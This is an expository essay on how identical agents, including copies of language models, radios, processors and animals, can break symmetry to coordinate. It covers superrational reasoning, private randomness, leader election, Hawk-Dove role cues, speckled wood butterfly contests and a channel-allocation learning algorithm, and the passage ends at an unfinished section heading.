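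Identical reasoners respond to the same cue in the same way even if each thinks the other is a stranger. Nor does believing that they are copies make two different agents identical. These beliefs do affect which action an agent chooses, though. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested models in games such as the prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar the other agent was. As the stated similarity rose, the models' written reasoning gave superrational reasons more often, in up to 96 per cent of cases, but rarely showed concern for the players' joint welfare. The models seem to have cooperated largely for their own benefit.

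Whether agent A should cooperate depends on what the other agent does when it doesn't copy A. In Aumann's prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Suppose the other agent copies A's choice with probability r and otherwise defects. A then expects 2r from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate if r is above 1/2. If the other agent otherwise does the opposite of A, A expects r + 6(1 − r) from defecting and should cooperate only if r is above 6/7. The models usually assumed that an agent that didn't copy them would defect, though a few assumed that it would do the opposite.

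### Inputs that differ

Copies with different inputs can act differently, but only if their procedure responds to the difference. Ezaki and colleagues tested this with groups of four calls to the same model, with a target of one third of the group participating. Each group's loss was the squared difference between this target and the share that participated. Four agents that each participated independently with probability 1/3 would have an average loss of 0.056.

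When each agent saw its own random identifier, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash had losses slightly below that. When all four agents in a group saw the same identifier, the average participation rate hardly changed, but 91 per cent of the GPT groups and 88 per cent of the Gemini groups were unanimous. If the agents had chosen independently, 19 and 22 per cent would have been. The losses were more than three times as large as they would have been with independent choices, and larger than if no agent had ever participated.

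In another condition, the four agents in a group had different identifiers created in the same millisecond. These identifiers begin with their creation time, so all four shared the same leading digits, which determine most of a number's size. The numbers were all low, and the two models participated 95 and 93 per cent of the time. The agents acted alike despite their different inputs because the rule they followed did not depend on the digits that differed.

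*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which fifty copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads each day. Each copy had its own record of recent journeys and a slightly different sensitivity to time. One broadcast named the road that had been less crowded the day before and warned that many drivers were likely to switch to it. About 96 per cent of the copies then took the other road, and the average journey took 95 minutes. An even split would have reduced that to 60. Groups of 20 people who received the same broadcast stayed close to an even split.

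Ordinary differences in surroundings are sometimes enough for identical agents to coordinate. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, Wang (2026) put twelve copies of a model on a circular three-lane track, with six copies moving in each direction. Each copy could see only the cells near it and remembered nothing. Two copies that met head-on usually had slightly different views, perhaps because only one of them could see a third agent. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 got past each other within the round in about half of these encounters, compared with about a fifth for copies of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the same differences in view helped the GPT-6.2 Astra copies less.

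### What private randomness adds

Sampling a language model's output often doesn't give each copy private randomness. Wang told four models that they were magnetic spins at a given temperature. Such a spin should take each of two states with a certain probability, but every model always chose the more probable state. In one reply, the model explained that it had no random number generator.

Wang then gave the models a die whose weights they could set. Each agent on a triangular grid had to choose one of three roles so that no two neighbours had the same one. In a position where an agent still had a conflict but every switch would create more, Claude Opus 5.5 rolled the die and moved in 21 of 96 trials, while the other three models almost never did. On a grid of 81 agents, only Claude reached an arrangement without conflicts.

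When Wang asked for its reasons in a separate set of trials, Claude always justified such moves with the symmetry argument. Two neighbours that share a role are in identical positions, so they will stay in conflict unless chance separates them. (Neighbours on the grid never actually moved at the same time, so the die helped there for a different reason, by getting agents out of dead ends.)

Telling models to randomise doesn't necessarily make their choices independent. Ezaki and colleagues added an instruction to participate with probability 1/3, at random and independently of the other agents. With a shared identifier, 61 per cent of GPT-6 Sol groups and 69 per cent of Gemini groups were still unanimous. Independent choices at the observed participation rates would have produced unanimity in 18 and 40 per cent of groups, respectively.

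Suppose, though, that two symmetric reasoners do have private randomness, and that each takes the first of two actions with probability p. The probability that they act differently is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

If two identical agents independently choose between two actions, each taking the first with probability p, they choose different actions with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2, when p is 1/2. A public cue, such as a coin flip, can't raise this limit. The agents may use a different p on heads than on tails, but they both use the same p each time, so the limit holds for each outcome and therefore on average. For n agents that must all choose different actions out of n, the limit is n!/nⁿ, which is 2/9 for three agents and about 0.09 for four.

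Patil and colleagues found this limit when they trained agents that share one learned policy. In their two-agent task, which rewards the agents only if they choose different actions, the ordinary methods succeeded about half the time. Their own method succeeded every time. Each agent drew a random number and showed it to the others, and the policy used the ranking to give the agents different behaviour. Sharing the numbers requires a message, which the two radios can't send.

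The channel game also has a cost for collisions, so p = 1/2 is not the best choice there. If both radios transmit with probability p, each expects

p(1 − p) · 1 + p² · (−c) = p − (1 + c)p².

Each radio's expected payoff is largest when both transmit with probability p = 1/(2(1 + c)), which gives each 1/(4(1 + c)). At c = 1, each should transmit a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of 1/8. In the mixed equilibrium, each radio transmits twice as often and has an average payoff of zero.

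| Average payoff for each radio | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Best symmetric policy | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Fair coin, with roles known | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The best symmetric policy is not a Nash equilibrium. If B follows it, A's expected payoff is 1/2 from transmitting and 0 from staying quiet, so A would gain by transmitting every time. But a radio that knows the other is its copy can't expect to make that change alone. If both transmitted every time, each would lose c in every round.

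This conflict between what is best for the pair and what tempts each member arises because the radios have separate payoffs. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) proves that it can't arise when all the agents share one payoff. In such a game, if the agents can't improve a symmetric policy by making a small change together, no agent can gain by departing from it alone. In the channel game, for example, if each radio's payoff were the pair's total and B followed the best symmetric policy, A would do equally well by transmitting or staying quiet.

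The chance of success falls as the group grows, but not to zero if only one agent has to act differently from the rest. *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (Hofstadter, 1983) describes twenty rational thinkers who each receive a letter offering a billion dollars to whoever replies, provided that exactly one does. If they all reason the same way without randomising, either all reply or none do, and nobody wins. The best symmetric policy is for each to reply with probability 1/20. Exactly one then replies with probability (19/20)¹⁹, about 0.38. As the number of players grows, this falls towards 1/e, about 0.37, which is also the limit on successful transmissions in ALOHA.

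### Electing a leader

Computer scientists face the same problem in networks of identical processors. In leader election, exactly one processor must become the leader, and each must know whether it is the leader. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that no deterministic program can guarantee this on a ring of identical processors.

*Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, by Itai and Rodeh, outlines an argument using a ring of four processors. If the processors all start in the same state and work in step, those on opposite sides of the ring send the same messages. They also receive the same messages, because their neighbours match too, so they move to the same next state at every step. If one ever declares itself leader, the one opposite does so as well. This holds however many messages the processors send, because a message from a processor in the same state contains nothing that could tell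 the two apart.

Itai and Rodeh, who published a first version of their work in 1981, solve the problem by giving each processor its own random number generator. Their simplest algorithm runs in phases and requires the processors to know the size of the ring. When *a* processors remain, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a* and sends a token around the ring. All the processors count the tokens that pass. If there is one, its sender becomes leader. If there are several, only their senders go on to the next phase, and if there are none, the same processors try again. The average number of phases approaches about 2.44 as the ring grows. The algorithm could run forever, but the probability that it does is zero.

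With two processors, a phase produces exactly one candidate half the time, which is the best symmetric reasoners can do in a single attempt. The processors need only two phases on average because they can see that an attempt has failed and try again. Radios that play the channel game repeatedly could also retry. Once one radio has transmitted alone, the two have different histories, and a program that records those histories can give the radios different roles from then on.

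The processors in this algorithm also use a shared clock to time the start of each phase. This public cue can't determine a leader, but it reduces the communication needed. The processors send, on average, a number of bits proportional to n, the size of the ring, while Itai and Rodeh's method for rings without a common clock needs a number proportional to n log n. If the processors had unique numbers, they wouldn't need randomness, because the one with the highest number could lead.

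### The identifiability problem

Copies do well in the left-right game and badly in games where they must differ, though in one sense these are the same game. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, a post by Bunthut on the forum LessWrong, describes two players who each choose heads or tails. The first version is the left-right game with the actions renamed, so each player gets 1 when the names match. The second version only swaps the names of the second player's options, so each player gets 1 when the names differ. The equilibria of both versions have the same payoffs, and classical game theory treats the names as irrelevant.

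Exact copies do better when they must match than when they must differ. To match, both can choose heads because it comes first in the alphabet, and they win. To differ, the best they can do is toss coins and win half the time. If their random number generators are also copies and give the same results, they always lose. Bunthut concludes that superrational reasoning must treat options differently depending on their names, which violates a standard condition of rationality, and that no better theory could avoid this.

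Commenters mostly accepted these results but disagreed about what they showed. One argued that agreement and symmetry breaking are well known in distributed computing to be fundamentally different problems, so a method that solves one needn't solve the other. Bunthut replied that the results were meant to challenge some people's hope that a decision theory for agents that reason about their own algorithms would lead to a neater game theory. Here the result is less neat than the classical one.

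They also disagreed about whether messages would help. Bunthut argued that a copy learns nothing from a message, since it can work out what it would have sent itself. The commenter replied that independent coin tosses make the messages informative. Each copy tosses a coin n times to make a binary number, they exchange numbers, and the one with the smaller number plays 0 while the other plays 1. They tie with probability 1/2ⁿ. Both are right under their own assumptions, since the ring shows that messages don't separate deterministic copies but do help copies that have private randomness.

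Another reply was that players who can see their own numbers can easily act differently, because player 1 can choose option 1 and player 2 option 2. On this view, what matters is whether the players can detect any difference between themselves or their surroundings. Bunthut agreed that the examples assume they can't, and added that copies who see different numbers needn't act alike in a prisoner's dilemma either. The commenter also suggested that agents without traffic lights might coordinate on some other signal, which could explain practices like reading entrails. But entrails that everyone can inspect are a public cue, so copies would still need to know which of them the omen favours.

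Suppose two copies of an agent walk towards each other along a corridor that runs east to west. To pass, one must take the north side and the other the south side. They do this if both keep left, because they face opposite ways. They therefore pass every time if their shared procedure chooses between left and right, but collide every time if it chooses between north and south.

The possible movements and payoffs are the same in both cases, but the procedure's output translates into movement differently. The argument for identical responses guarantees only identical outputs. Bunthut is therefore right that a payoff table doesn't determine how well copies can do. The problem seems to lie more in the table, which doesn't record how the options look to each agent, than in the copies' reasoning.

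### Language models playing their own copies

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well copies of a language model coordinate without communicating. The researchers ran about 53,000 games with two large commercial models (Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna) and eleven smaller models with public weights. They told each copy that the other players were running the same model. In the two-player games, each copy saw a payoff table with two to ten actions per player and gave a probability for each action.

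The score compares the copies' expected joint payoff, a, with three benchmarks. N is the joint payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium, O is the best joint payoff in the table, and W is the worst. The score is

(a − N)/(O − N) if a is at least N, and (a − N)/(N − W) if it is less.

A score of 0 means the copies did as well as they would at the equilibrium, 1 means they reached the best outcome, and −1 means they reached the worst.

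The commercial models did best. Gemini scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. Model size did not predict performance, and some of the smaller models also did well in games that reward matching actions. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt, where both players do best by taking the same risk, and in a game where both benefit from contributing to a common good. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5 in the anti-coordination game, where the players gain by choosing different actions.

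Matching was much harder in teams. The researchers split four to six copies of a model into two teams and left out the commercial models because of the cost. In the team version of the coordination game, no model scored above 0.13 with two actions, and eight of the eleven did worse than the equilibrium. With three actions, most models scored below zero in nearly every type of game.

Sinishaw and colleagues also rotated the names of the actions, so that a model that prefers the first option would not appear to coordinate. This works only if the two copies see the options in different orders, and the paper doesn't say whether they did. If both see the same order, a shared preference for the first option makes them match in every rotation.

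The paper explains the poor anti-coordination scores with the symmetry argument. The copies had the same information and no player number to break the tie, so they tended to make the same choice. In a two-action game, copies that both choose the first action with probability p score −(1 − 2p)², assuming that the payoff is the same whichever way they differ. A score of −0.5 then means that both copies give the same action a probability of about 85 per cent.

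But the same formula makes the commercial models' success hard to explain. Copies that use the same probabilities can't score above 0 with two actions. They can do somewhat better with more actions, because random choices are less likely to coincide and the score scales gains and losses separately. With k actions, their expected score is at most 1 − 2/k, which averages 0.57 across games with two to ten actions. GPT-5.6 scored at least 0.86 in the anti-coordination game, so something probably distinguished its copies from one another.

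The copies may have had a role cue to break the tie, since the paper says the researchers queried them as "Players 1 and 2". If the prompts included those labels, the copy that saw "Player 1" could take the first action and the other could take the second. A copy might also have been able to tell from the payoff table whether its own actions were the rows or the columns. This can't be checked yet, because the paper doesn't print the prompts and the researchers plan to release their code only once a publisher accepts the paper. If the labels were visible, the smaller models had a way to break the tie and failed to use it.

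## Cues that give each agent a different role

A role cue, such as the labels "Player 1" and "Player 2", can separate even identical agents if they see different values, each knows how the other's value differs from its own, and their rules are compatible. A radio that knows only its own serial number can't use the rule "the lower number transmits", because it can't tell whether its number is lower. If A transmits when it is the northern radio and B transmits when it is the southern one, their rules are incompatible, and they collide whenever A is in the north. Agents that reason identically always have compatible rules because they share the same rule, so identical reasoning helps them use a role cue even though it prevents them from using a public cue to act differently.

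The coin solution to the channel game works only if the two radios already have different roles, which their positions on a map can supply. If each radio knows which of them is further north, the northern one can transmit on heads and the southern one on tails. The coin only makes the arrangement fair, so agents can do without it if their roles change from one encounter to the next, as they do for animals that are sometimes owners and sometimes intruders.

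### The Hawk-Dove contest

Suppose two animals contest a resource worth V, such as a territory. An animal that plays Hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury, which costs C. One that plays Dove only displays, and retreats if the other attacks. Two Hawks are equally likely to win, as are two Doves. Biologists measure these payoffs in expected offspring. With V = 4 and C = 10, an animal gets:

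| | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Plays Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| Plays Dove | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) looked for the evolutionarily stable strategies of games like this one. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a rare mutant with a different strategy can't spread in a population that uses it. The mutant must either do worse than residents do against residents, or do equally well against residents but worse than residents do against mutants.

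A population of Doves would average 2 each, but a mutant Hawk would get 4 from every contest and spread. If the animals can't tell their roles apart, the stable strategy is to play Hawk with the probability p that makes Hawk and Dove equally good:

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2.

This gives p = V/C and an average payoff of (V/2)(1 − V/C). With these numbers, each animal plays Hawk 40 per cent of the time and averages 1.2.

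Suppose one animal (the owner) arrives before the other (the intruder) in every contest, both know which came first, and each animal is the owner in half of its contests. If owners play Hawk and intruders play Dove, the owner gets V and the intruder gets 0, without a fight. Each animal averages V/2, or 2. No other arrangement can give the two animals a higher average, because they never get more than V between them.

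A mutant that always plays Hawk gets 4 as an owner, but as an intruder it fights the owner and gets −3, for an average of 0.5. A mutant that always plays Dove gets 2 as an owner, because it and the intruder both display, and 0 as an intruder, for an average of 1. Neither mutant can invade a population that averages 2.

The mixed strategy stops being stable once the animals can recognise their roles. Against animals that play Hawk 40 per cent of the time, a mutant with the owner rule averages 1.2, the same as everyone else. But mutants average 2 against each other, while a resident averages only 0.8 against a mutant, so the owner rule spreads.

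All this requires V to be less than C, because otherwise an intruder does at least as well by fighting as by retreating. Parker and Rubenstein similarly argue in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* that the rule is stable only if the fight an intruder would face is damaging enough. But such fights don't normally happen in a population that follows the rule.

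### Why the reverse rule is also stable

The role cue tells the animals apart but doesn't determine which of them wins, because nothing in the payoff table favours owners. If intruders play Hawk and owners play Dove, the average is again 2, and mutants that always play Hawk or always play Dove again average 0.5 and 1. A mutant that follows the owner rule does even worse, getting −3 as an owner and 2 as an intruder, for an average of −0.5. Once either rule is established, mutants that follow the other therefore can't spread.

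No compromise between the two rules is stable. If the two contestants always have different roles and know them, a stable strategy can't involve randomising in either role. Reinhard Selten proved this in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts*, which appeared as a working paper in 1978 and was published in 1980.

Geritz (2011) gives a short proof, in a set of lecture notes, that a strategy isn't stable if intruders randomise. If it were stable, the actions they randomise between would have to be equally good against the population's owners. A mutant could then always take one of these actions as an intruder and behave like everyone else as an owner. Because mutant and resident owners behave alike, the mutant does no worse as an intruder when mutants become common. Residents therefore have no advantage over it in any contest, so the original strategy isn't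 stable.

These stable strategies are also correlated equilibria, with the roles acting as the signals. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* proves more generally that, in contests where roles don't affect payoffs, the patterns of play that evolution can hold stable are exactly the correlated equilibria that treat both players alike and in which any deviation lowers the payoff of the player who deviates. Aumann's private signals in Chicken, which give each driver an expected payoff of 5, meet both conditions, so animals with suitable roles could in principle evolve to use them.

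Maynard Smith and Parker call a difference between contestants an uncorrelated asymmetry if it affects neither what the contestants stand to gain nor their chances in a fight. They write that "No example can be given", since any real difference probably has some effect. They study this idealised case because, if even a completely irrelevant difference can settle contests, a real difference need not be large to do so.

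A relevant difference between contestants makes one rule more natural but doesn't always exclude its reverse. Suppose the larger animal wins a fight with probability x. In a population where the larger animal always gives way, a larger animal that fought instead would expect a payoff of 4x − 10(1 − x). This is negative if x is below about 0.71, so the population would be stable even though the weaker animal always wins the contest. Maynard Smith and Parker call such rules paradoxical and doubt that they occur in nature. For contests won by whichever animal persists longer, they show that a population that at first ignores a difference in what the contestants stand to gain can evolve the common-sense rule but not the paradoxical one. So a cue that is slightly correlated with payoffs can favour one rule over its reverse, which an arbitrary cue can't do.

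### Speckled wood butterflies

The best-known test of the owner rule began as a break from studying birds. In the summer of 1976, Nick Davies had just finished a doctorate on pied wagtails at Oxford and was living in Wytham Woods, where he noticed male speckled wood butterflies chasing each other out of patches of sunlight. Sridhar (2018) interviewed him about the study forty years later, in *Revisiting Davies 1978*.

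Davies marked several hundred butterflies and watched them from 25 July to 30 August. Some males perched in sunspots on the forest floor and waited for females, while others patrolled the canopy. When a canopy male flew down to an occupied sunspot, the two flew in a spiral and the intruder left, usually within seconds.

He first removed owners from their sunspots. Each time, a newcomer settled there and began to defend the spot, so canopy males evidently wanted sunspots and the owners had been keeping them out. He then released the original owner after a newcomer had moved in. The newcomer always won, even if it had been there for only a minute or two and the original owner had held the spot for hours. To check that captivity hadn't put the owners off, he released some onto empty sunspots, and they quickly took them back.

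In his most difficult experiment, he slipped a second male onto an occupied sunspot without the first one noticing, which he managed in only five cases. When the two males eventually met, they fought unusually fiercely. Each had apparently been behaving as the owner, so the cue no longer gave them different roles.

These results fit the owner rule well. The same two males swapped outcomes when they swapped roles, which lasting differences in strength do not easily explain. Maynard Smith and Parker had already described two similar cases. In one, Gilbert let two male swallowtail butterflies occupy the same hilltop on alternate days. After two weeks he released both on the same day, and they had a long and damaging fight. In the other, Hans Kummer gave a male baboon 15 minutes to bond with an unfamiliar female while a second male watched. The second male then left the pair alone. When Kummer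 reversed the males' roles with another female, the male who was with her first again kept her.

### Whether ownership was ever an arbitrary cue

In 1998, Stutt and Willmer proposed another explanation for the butterfly results, that the warmer male wins. A male in a sunspot warms up, while one in a net may cool down, so swapping the owners could also have swapped their temperatures. Releasing captives onto empty sunspots doesn't rule this out, because a cool male might be able to reclaim an empty spot but not win an occupied one. Davies told Sridhar that he had not considered temperature because the canopy males were in warm sunshine too, and that later studies have cast doubt on the idea.

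Other evidence is harder to reconcile with an arbitrary rule. Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, filmed males fighting over sunspots for an average of 50 seconds on the first day and 85 seconds on the second, with shorter contests later. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, concluded from their own work that residency is not an arbitrary cue in this species. They suggested that a male's disposition may help settle contests, and *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* supports this. In contests without a clear owner, more active and exploratory males were more likely to win, while age and body shape mattered little. If such males win sunspots more often, they will be over-represented among owners.

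Motivation also affects who wins. In *Game theory in biology*, Leimar and McNamara (2023) describe an experiment in a large outdoor cage in which males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer in contests and won more often. They also cite field observations that contradict the result of Davies's swap. When an owner left its sunspot for a while and another male moved in, the previous owner typically won it back.

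Davies now thinks he adopted the arbitrary explanation too quickly. He suspects that ownership usually goes with some real difference in ability, even if only in finding territories quickly. He thinks the contests were short because sunspots were plentiful that summer and most canopy males eventually got one, so a fight wasn't worth the trouble. That seems plausible, though a sunspot does have real value. In *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) found that residents mated about twice as often as non-residents in an enclosure with a single sunspot.

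In other species, owning a territory can give an animal more to fight for. In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, Krebs removed pairs of great tits and released them after replacements had moved in. The longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to defeat the former residents. A bird that has learned its way around a territory probably values it more. Davies had expected the same of his butterflies, but they have little to learn about a sunspot because it moves across the forest floor with the sun.

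Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, makes the more basic objection that V and C depend on which rule the population follows. Suppose territories last a long time, vacancies are rare, and only owners breed. If everyone respects ownership, an intruder that retreats will probably never breed, so it has almost nothing to lose by fighting. If C falls from 10 to 2 while V stays at 4, an intruder expects 1 from a fight and 0 from retreating, and the owner rule collapses. Grafen calls this the desperado effect. It can undermine any role cue, including adult size, that leaves some individuals permanently on the losing side. Age is safer if the old win, because the young can wait their turn, but the old would have no reason to respect a rule that favoured the young.

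The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to the reverse rule, under which intruders always win. Each winner becomes an owner and loses to the next intruder, so winning is worth little. Davies thinks this absurd cycle should have made people suspicious of the simple model, in which the two rules look equally good.

Grafen accepts that speckled wood butterflies may escape the desperado effect, since sunspots come and go within hours. He also asks why an intruder would approach an owner if it knew it would lose, and answers that it is trying to find out whether the sunspot is occupied. If so, many of the short spiral flights were not contests. More generally, animals may test several owners before fighting the weakest, so an observer would see many easy wins for owners and few real fights.

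Ownership was therefore probably never independent of strength and motivation in these butterflies. Leimar and McNamara think owners in general tend to win because they fight better or value the resource more. The mathematics of the owner rule still holds, since it shows only that an arbitrary cue could settle contests, but there is little evidence that animals rely on one. An arbitrary role cue is easier to arrange for machines, because their serial numbers can be unrelated to how well they transmit.

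### Creating roles with a random first round

Identical agents without a role cue can sometimes create one. *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games* (Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers, 2012) studies players who repeatedly face the same choice. In the two-player version, each player demands either 2 or 1. Both get what they demanded if their demands differ, and nothing if they match. The players have no names or other known differences, so they must use the same strategy, meaning the same mapping from past events to actions.

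The two players randomise with the same probabilities until one demands 2 and the other demands 1. Each remembers its own demand, so the same strategy can assign them different actions from then on. These histories come from the players' own actions, so they aren't strictly an environmental cue, but they serve as a role cue.

Players settle into different roles faster if they will take turns in the better role than if one of them will keep it. Suppose that each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, and that whoever gets 2 first will get it in every later round. Both players then have a strong incentive to demand 2. In the symmetric equilibrium, each does so about 91 per cent of the time until one succeeds, so their demands differ in only 16 per cent of those rounds. Each expects a weighted average of about 0.99 per round, slightly less than the 1 it would get by accepting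 the worse role at once. If the players will instead alternate between 2 and 1, each initially demands 2 about 55 per cent of the time, so their demands differ in about half of those rounds, and each expects about 1.36.

Kuzmics and colleagues prove that unequal payoffs remain inefficient however patient the players are, at least if the players use the same probabilities after every failed round. Patient players lose less from each round of delay, but they also compete harder for the better role.

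Simple alternation still slightly favours whoever gets 2 first, because that player is ahead after every odd round and never behind. The Thue-Morse sequence is fairer. It starts with A and repeatedly adds a copy of itself with the letters swapped, giving AB, then ABBA, then ABBABAAB, and so on. Each letter shows which player gets the better payoff in that round. Very patient players would produce this order if they always gave the better payoff to whoever had received less so far, counting later rounds for slightly less. With the 90 per cent weighting, getting 2 first gives an advantage of about 0.05 per round under alternation and about 0.0003 under the Thue-Morse order.

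Kuzmics and colleagues show that the Thue-Morse order is the most efficient choice for sufficiently patient players, but no machine with a fixed number of memory states can generate it. Simple rotation needs very little memory and is almost as efficient. In their laboratory experiments with two and three players, people overwhelmingly chose rotation. Before they began rotating, they randomised almost evenly, as players should if they expect equal shares.

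Agents can create roles this way only if they can observe enough of what happened. In the two-player game, each player can work out the other's demand from its own demand and payoff. If they got no feedback and no payoffs until the end, neither would know during the game that their demands had differed, so they would stay in identical positions. The radios have a similar problem. When A transmits alone, it learns from its success that B was quiet. But unless B can listen to the channel, it can't tell whether A transmitted or also stayed quiet, so it doesn't know that the roles now exist.

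## How agents learn to use a cue that has no meaning of its own

If quiet radios can listen to the channel, identical radios can create their own roles and use a cue to take turns in the better role. Cigler and Faltings designed a learning algorithm that does this whenever there are at least as many radios as channels. The cue can be any changing value that all the radios observe. A radio that transmits finds out whether its transmission got through, and a radio that stays quiet can check whether one channel was free.

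### The channel-allocation algorithm

Each agent keeps a table with one entry for each value of the cue. An entry is either a channel to transmit on or "quiet". All the agents follow the same steps:

1. At the start, each agent fills every entry with a randomly chosen channel, so every agent will try to transmit whatever the cue shows.
2. In each round, the agent follows the entry for the cue's current value. If the entry is "quiet", the agent picks a channel at random and listens to it.
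3. An agent that transmits successfully leaves the entry alone. After a collision, it changes the entry to "quiet" with probability p.
4. A quiet agent that finds its chosen channel free writes that channel into the entry. If the channel is busy, the entry stays "quiet".

Suppose two radios share one channel, p is 1/2, and the cue is whether the minute is even or odd. With only one channel to choose from, both radios start with "transmit" in both entries. The first few minutes might go like this:

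| Minute | A | B | Result | Change to the tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | transmits | transmits | collision | A backs off for even minutes |
| 3 | transmits | transmits | collision | both back off for odd minutes |
| 4 | listens | transmits | B succeeds | none |
| 5 | listens | listens | channel idle | both claim odd minutes |
| 6 | listens | transmits | B succeeds | none |
| 7 | transmits | transmits | collision | B backs off for odd minutes |
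| 8 | listens | transmits | B succeeds | none |
| 9 | transmits | listens | A succeeds | none |

From here on the radios alternate. Neither table changes again, because the radio that transmits always succeeds and the other always detects a busy channel.

The expected number of wasted rounds for each cue value is easy to work out. After a collision, exactly one radio backs off with probability 2p(1 − p), which settles that value. With probability (1 − p)² neither backs off and they collide again. With probability p² both back off, which wastes another round in silence before the next collision. If T is the expected number of wasted rounds, then

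T = 1 + (1 − p)²T + p²(1 + T), so T = (1 + p²)/(2p(1 − p)).

T is 2.5 when p is 1/2, and its minimum is about 2.41, when p is about 0.41. Backing off too readily is worse than backing off too rarely, because T is about 10 when p is 0.9 but only 5.6 when p is 0.1.

Private randomness separates the two radios, not the cue, and they learn from the feedback when they have separated. Without a cue, the algorithm would still end with one radio transmitting alone, but that radio would keep the channel permanently. The cue creates a separate contest for each of its values, so different radios can win different contests. With two values, there is an even chance that each radio wins one; otherwise, one radio wins both.

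The radios don't have to use the same labels for the cue's values. If A's clock is exactly one minute fast, it shows an even minute whenever B's shows an odd one, but each radio fills in its table using its own clock, so they learn to alternate just as well.

### Speed and fairness

Cigler and Faltings prove that, for N agents, one channel and one cue value, the expected time to settle grows no faster than (log N)/(p(1 − p)). Each collision removes a fraction p of the remaining contenders on average, so their number shrinks geometrically. It might drop from several to zero, in which case every agent hears a free channel and starts again. But the probability of reaching a single contender first is more than 1 − p, so few restarts are needed unless p is high.

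With C channels and K cue values, the bound is proportional to

(K log K + 2K) · C/(1 − p) · (C + (log N)/p).

The factor K log K allows for a cue whose values come up at random, since the agents may wait a long time for the rarer ones. In simulations with 64 agents, the time they took to settle grew roughly in proportion to K. Once they settle, exactly one agent uses each channel at each value of the cue, which is an efficient correlated equilibrium.

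More cue values make the result fairer. Each agent wins a channel at any given value with probability C/N, independently of the other values, so its share evens out as values are added, much as the proportion of heads does over many coin tosses. Cigler and Faltings measure fairness with the Jain index, which is 1 when every agent gets the same amount. If X is the number of values at which an agent transmits, the index is

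(E[X])²/E[X²] = CK/(CK + N − C).

For two radios on one channel, this gives an index of 1/2 with one cue value, 2/3 with two and about 0.91 with ten. Larger groups need many more values. For example, 64 agents on one channel need 567 values to reach an index of 0.9. The agents can do better with the same cue if those trying to transmit at many values back off more readily than the others.

A guarantee of correlated equilibrium does not ensure that agents will share the channels. Agents using either of two general-purpose learning algorithms provably approach the set of correlated equilibria, but that set includes every Nash equilibrium. When Cigler and Faltings ran these algorithms on the channel game without a cue, a few agents always ended up with permanent control of the channels. Both algorithms also took longer to settle than the specialised one.

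### Noise, newcomers and restarts

Cigler and Faltings tested groups of 32 agents that sometimes misread the cue, each independently of the others. Throughput held up until each agent misread it about one time in ten, probably because, with many agents per channel, most table entries are "quiet", so an agent that looks up the wrong entry usually does no harm. The researchers compare these errors to clock drift, but a clock that slips once and then keeps time shifts every later reading, so the agents have to learn their tables again.

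Errors in the feedback did more damage, and throughput dropped sharply when the error rate reached about 1 per cent. Suppose 31 quiet agents are listening to a busy channel and each has a 1 per cent chance of hearing it as free. In about 27 per cent of rounds, at least one will wrongly claim the channel and later collide with the agent that holds it.

Agents can end up with unequal shares of the channel when some join late. In one test, a quarter of the agents settled first and the rest joined one at a time. When newcomers began by transmitting at every cue value on a single channel, the last quarter to join ended up with about 4.5 times the throughput of the first quarter. When newcomers began at only their fair share of values, the last quarter got about a fifth as much as the first. In this second case, a newcomer collides every time it transmits, while an established agent collides only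 at the few values the newcomer has chosen, so established agents back off less.

Restarts are worse, because an agent that loses its table disturbs everyone else. With 32 agents, one channel and 160 cue values, throughput fell to about that of random access when each agent had a one in 10,000 chance of restarting in any round, or roughly one restart across the network every 300 rounds. With 32 cue values, throughput fell this far only when restarts were about ten times as frequent. A cue with many values is fairer once the agents have learned it, but they take longer to learn it and to recover from restarts.

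### A cue made from the agents' own transmissions

Wang, Wu and colleagues adapted the algorithm for wireless devices in their 2011 paper *Attachment Learning for Multi-Channel Allocation in Distributed OFDMA Networks*. They had the devices produce the cue themselves rather than use background noise on some frequency, because wireless conditions are too uncertain for devices to rely on that noise. Each sender adds a narrow signal to its data at a randomly chosen position within its part of the frequency band. Every device has a second radio that monitors the whole band and reads these positions. With three subchannels and five positions in each, the reading might be 2, 3, 1, one of 125 possible combinations when all three are in use. The devices use the reading to look up their action for the next round.

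The paper by Wang and colleagues describes simulations in Python that used an added signal as the cue, although Cigler and Faltings describe the work as a real network that used the transmitted data. Wang and colleagues report up to 300 per cent more throughput than when devices chose channels at random.

The added signal is strictly a trace, not an environmental cue, but it works like a cue as long as every sender picks its position at random. A sender that chose its position deliberately could favour combinations for which its own table has it transmit. With three subchannels in use, however, it would control only one of the three numbers.

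### Learning to fish in turns

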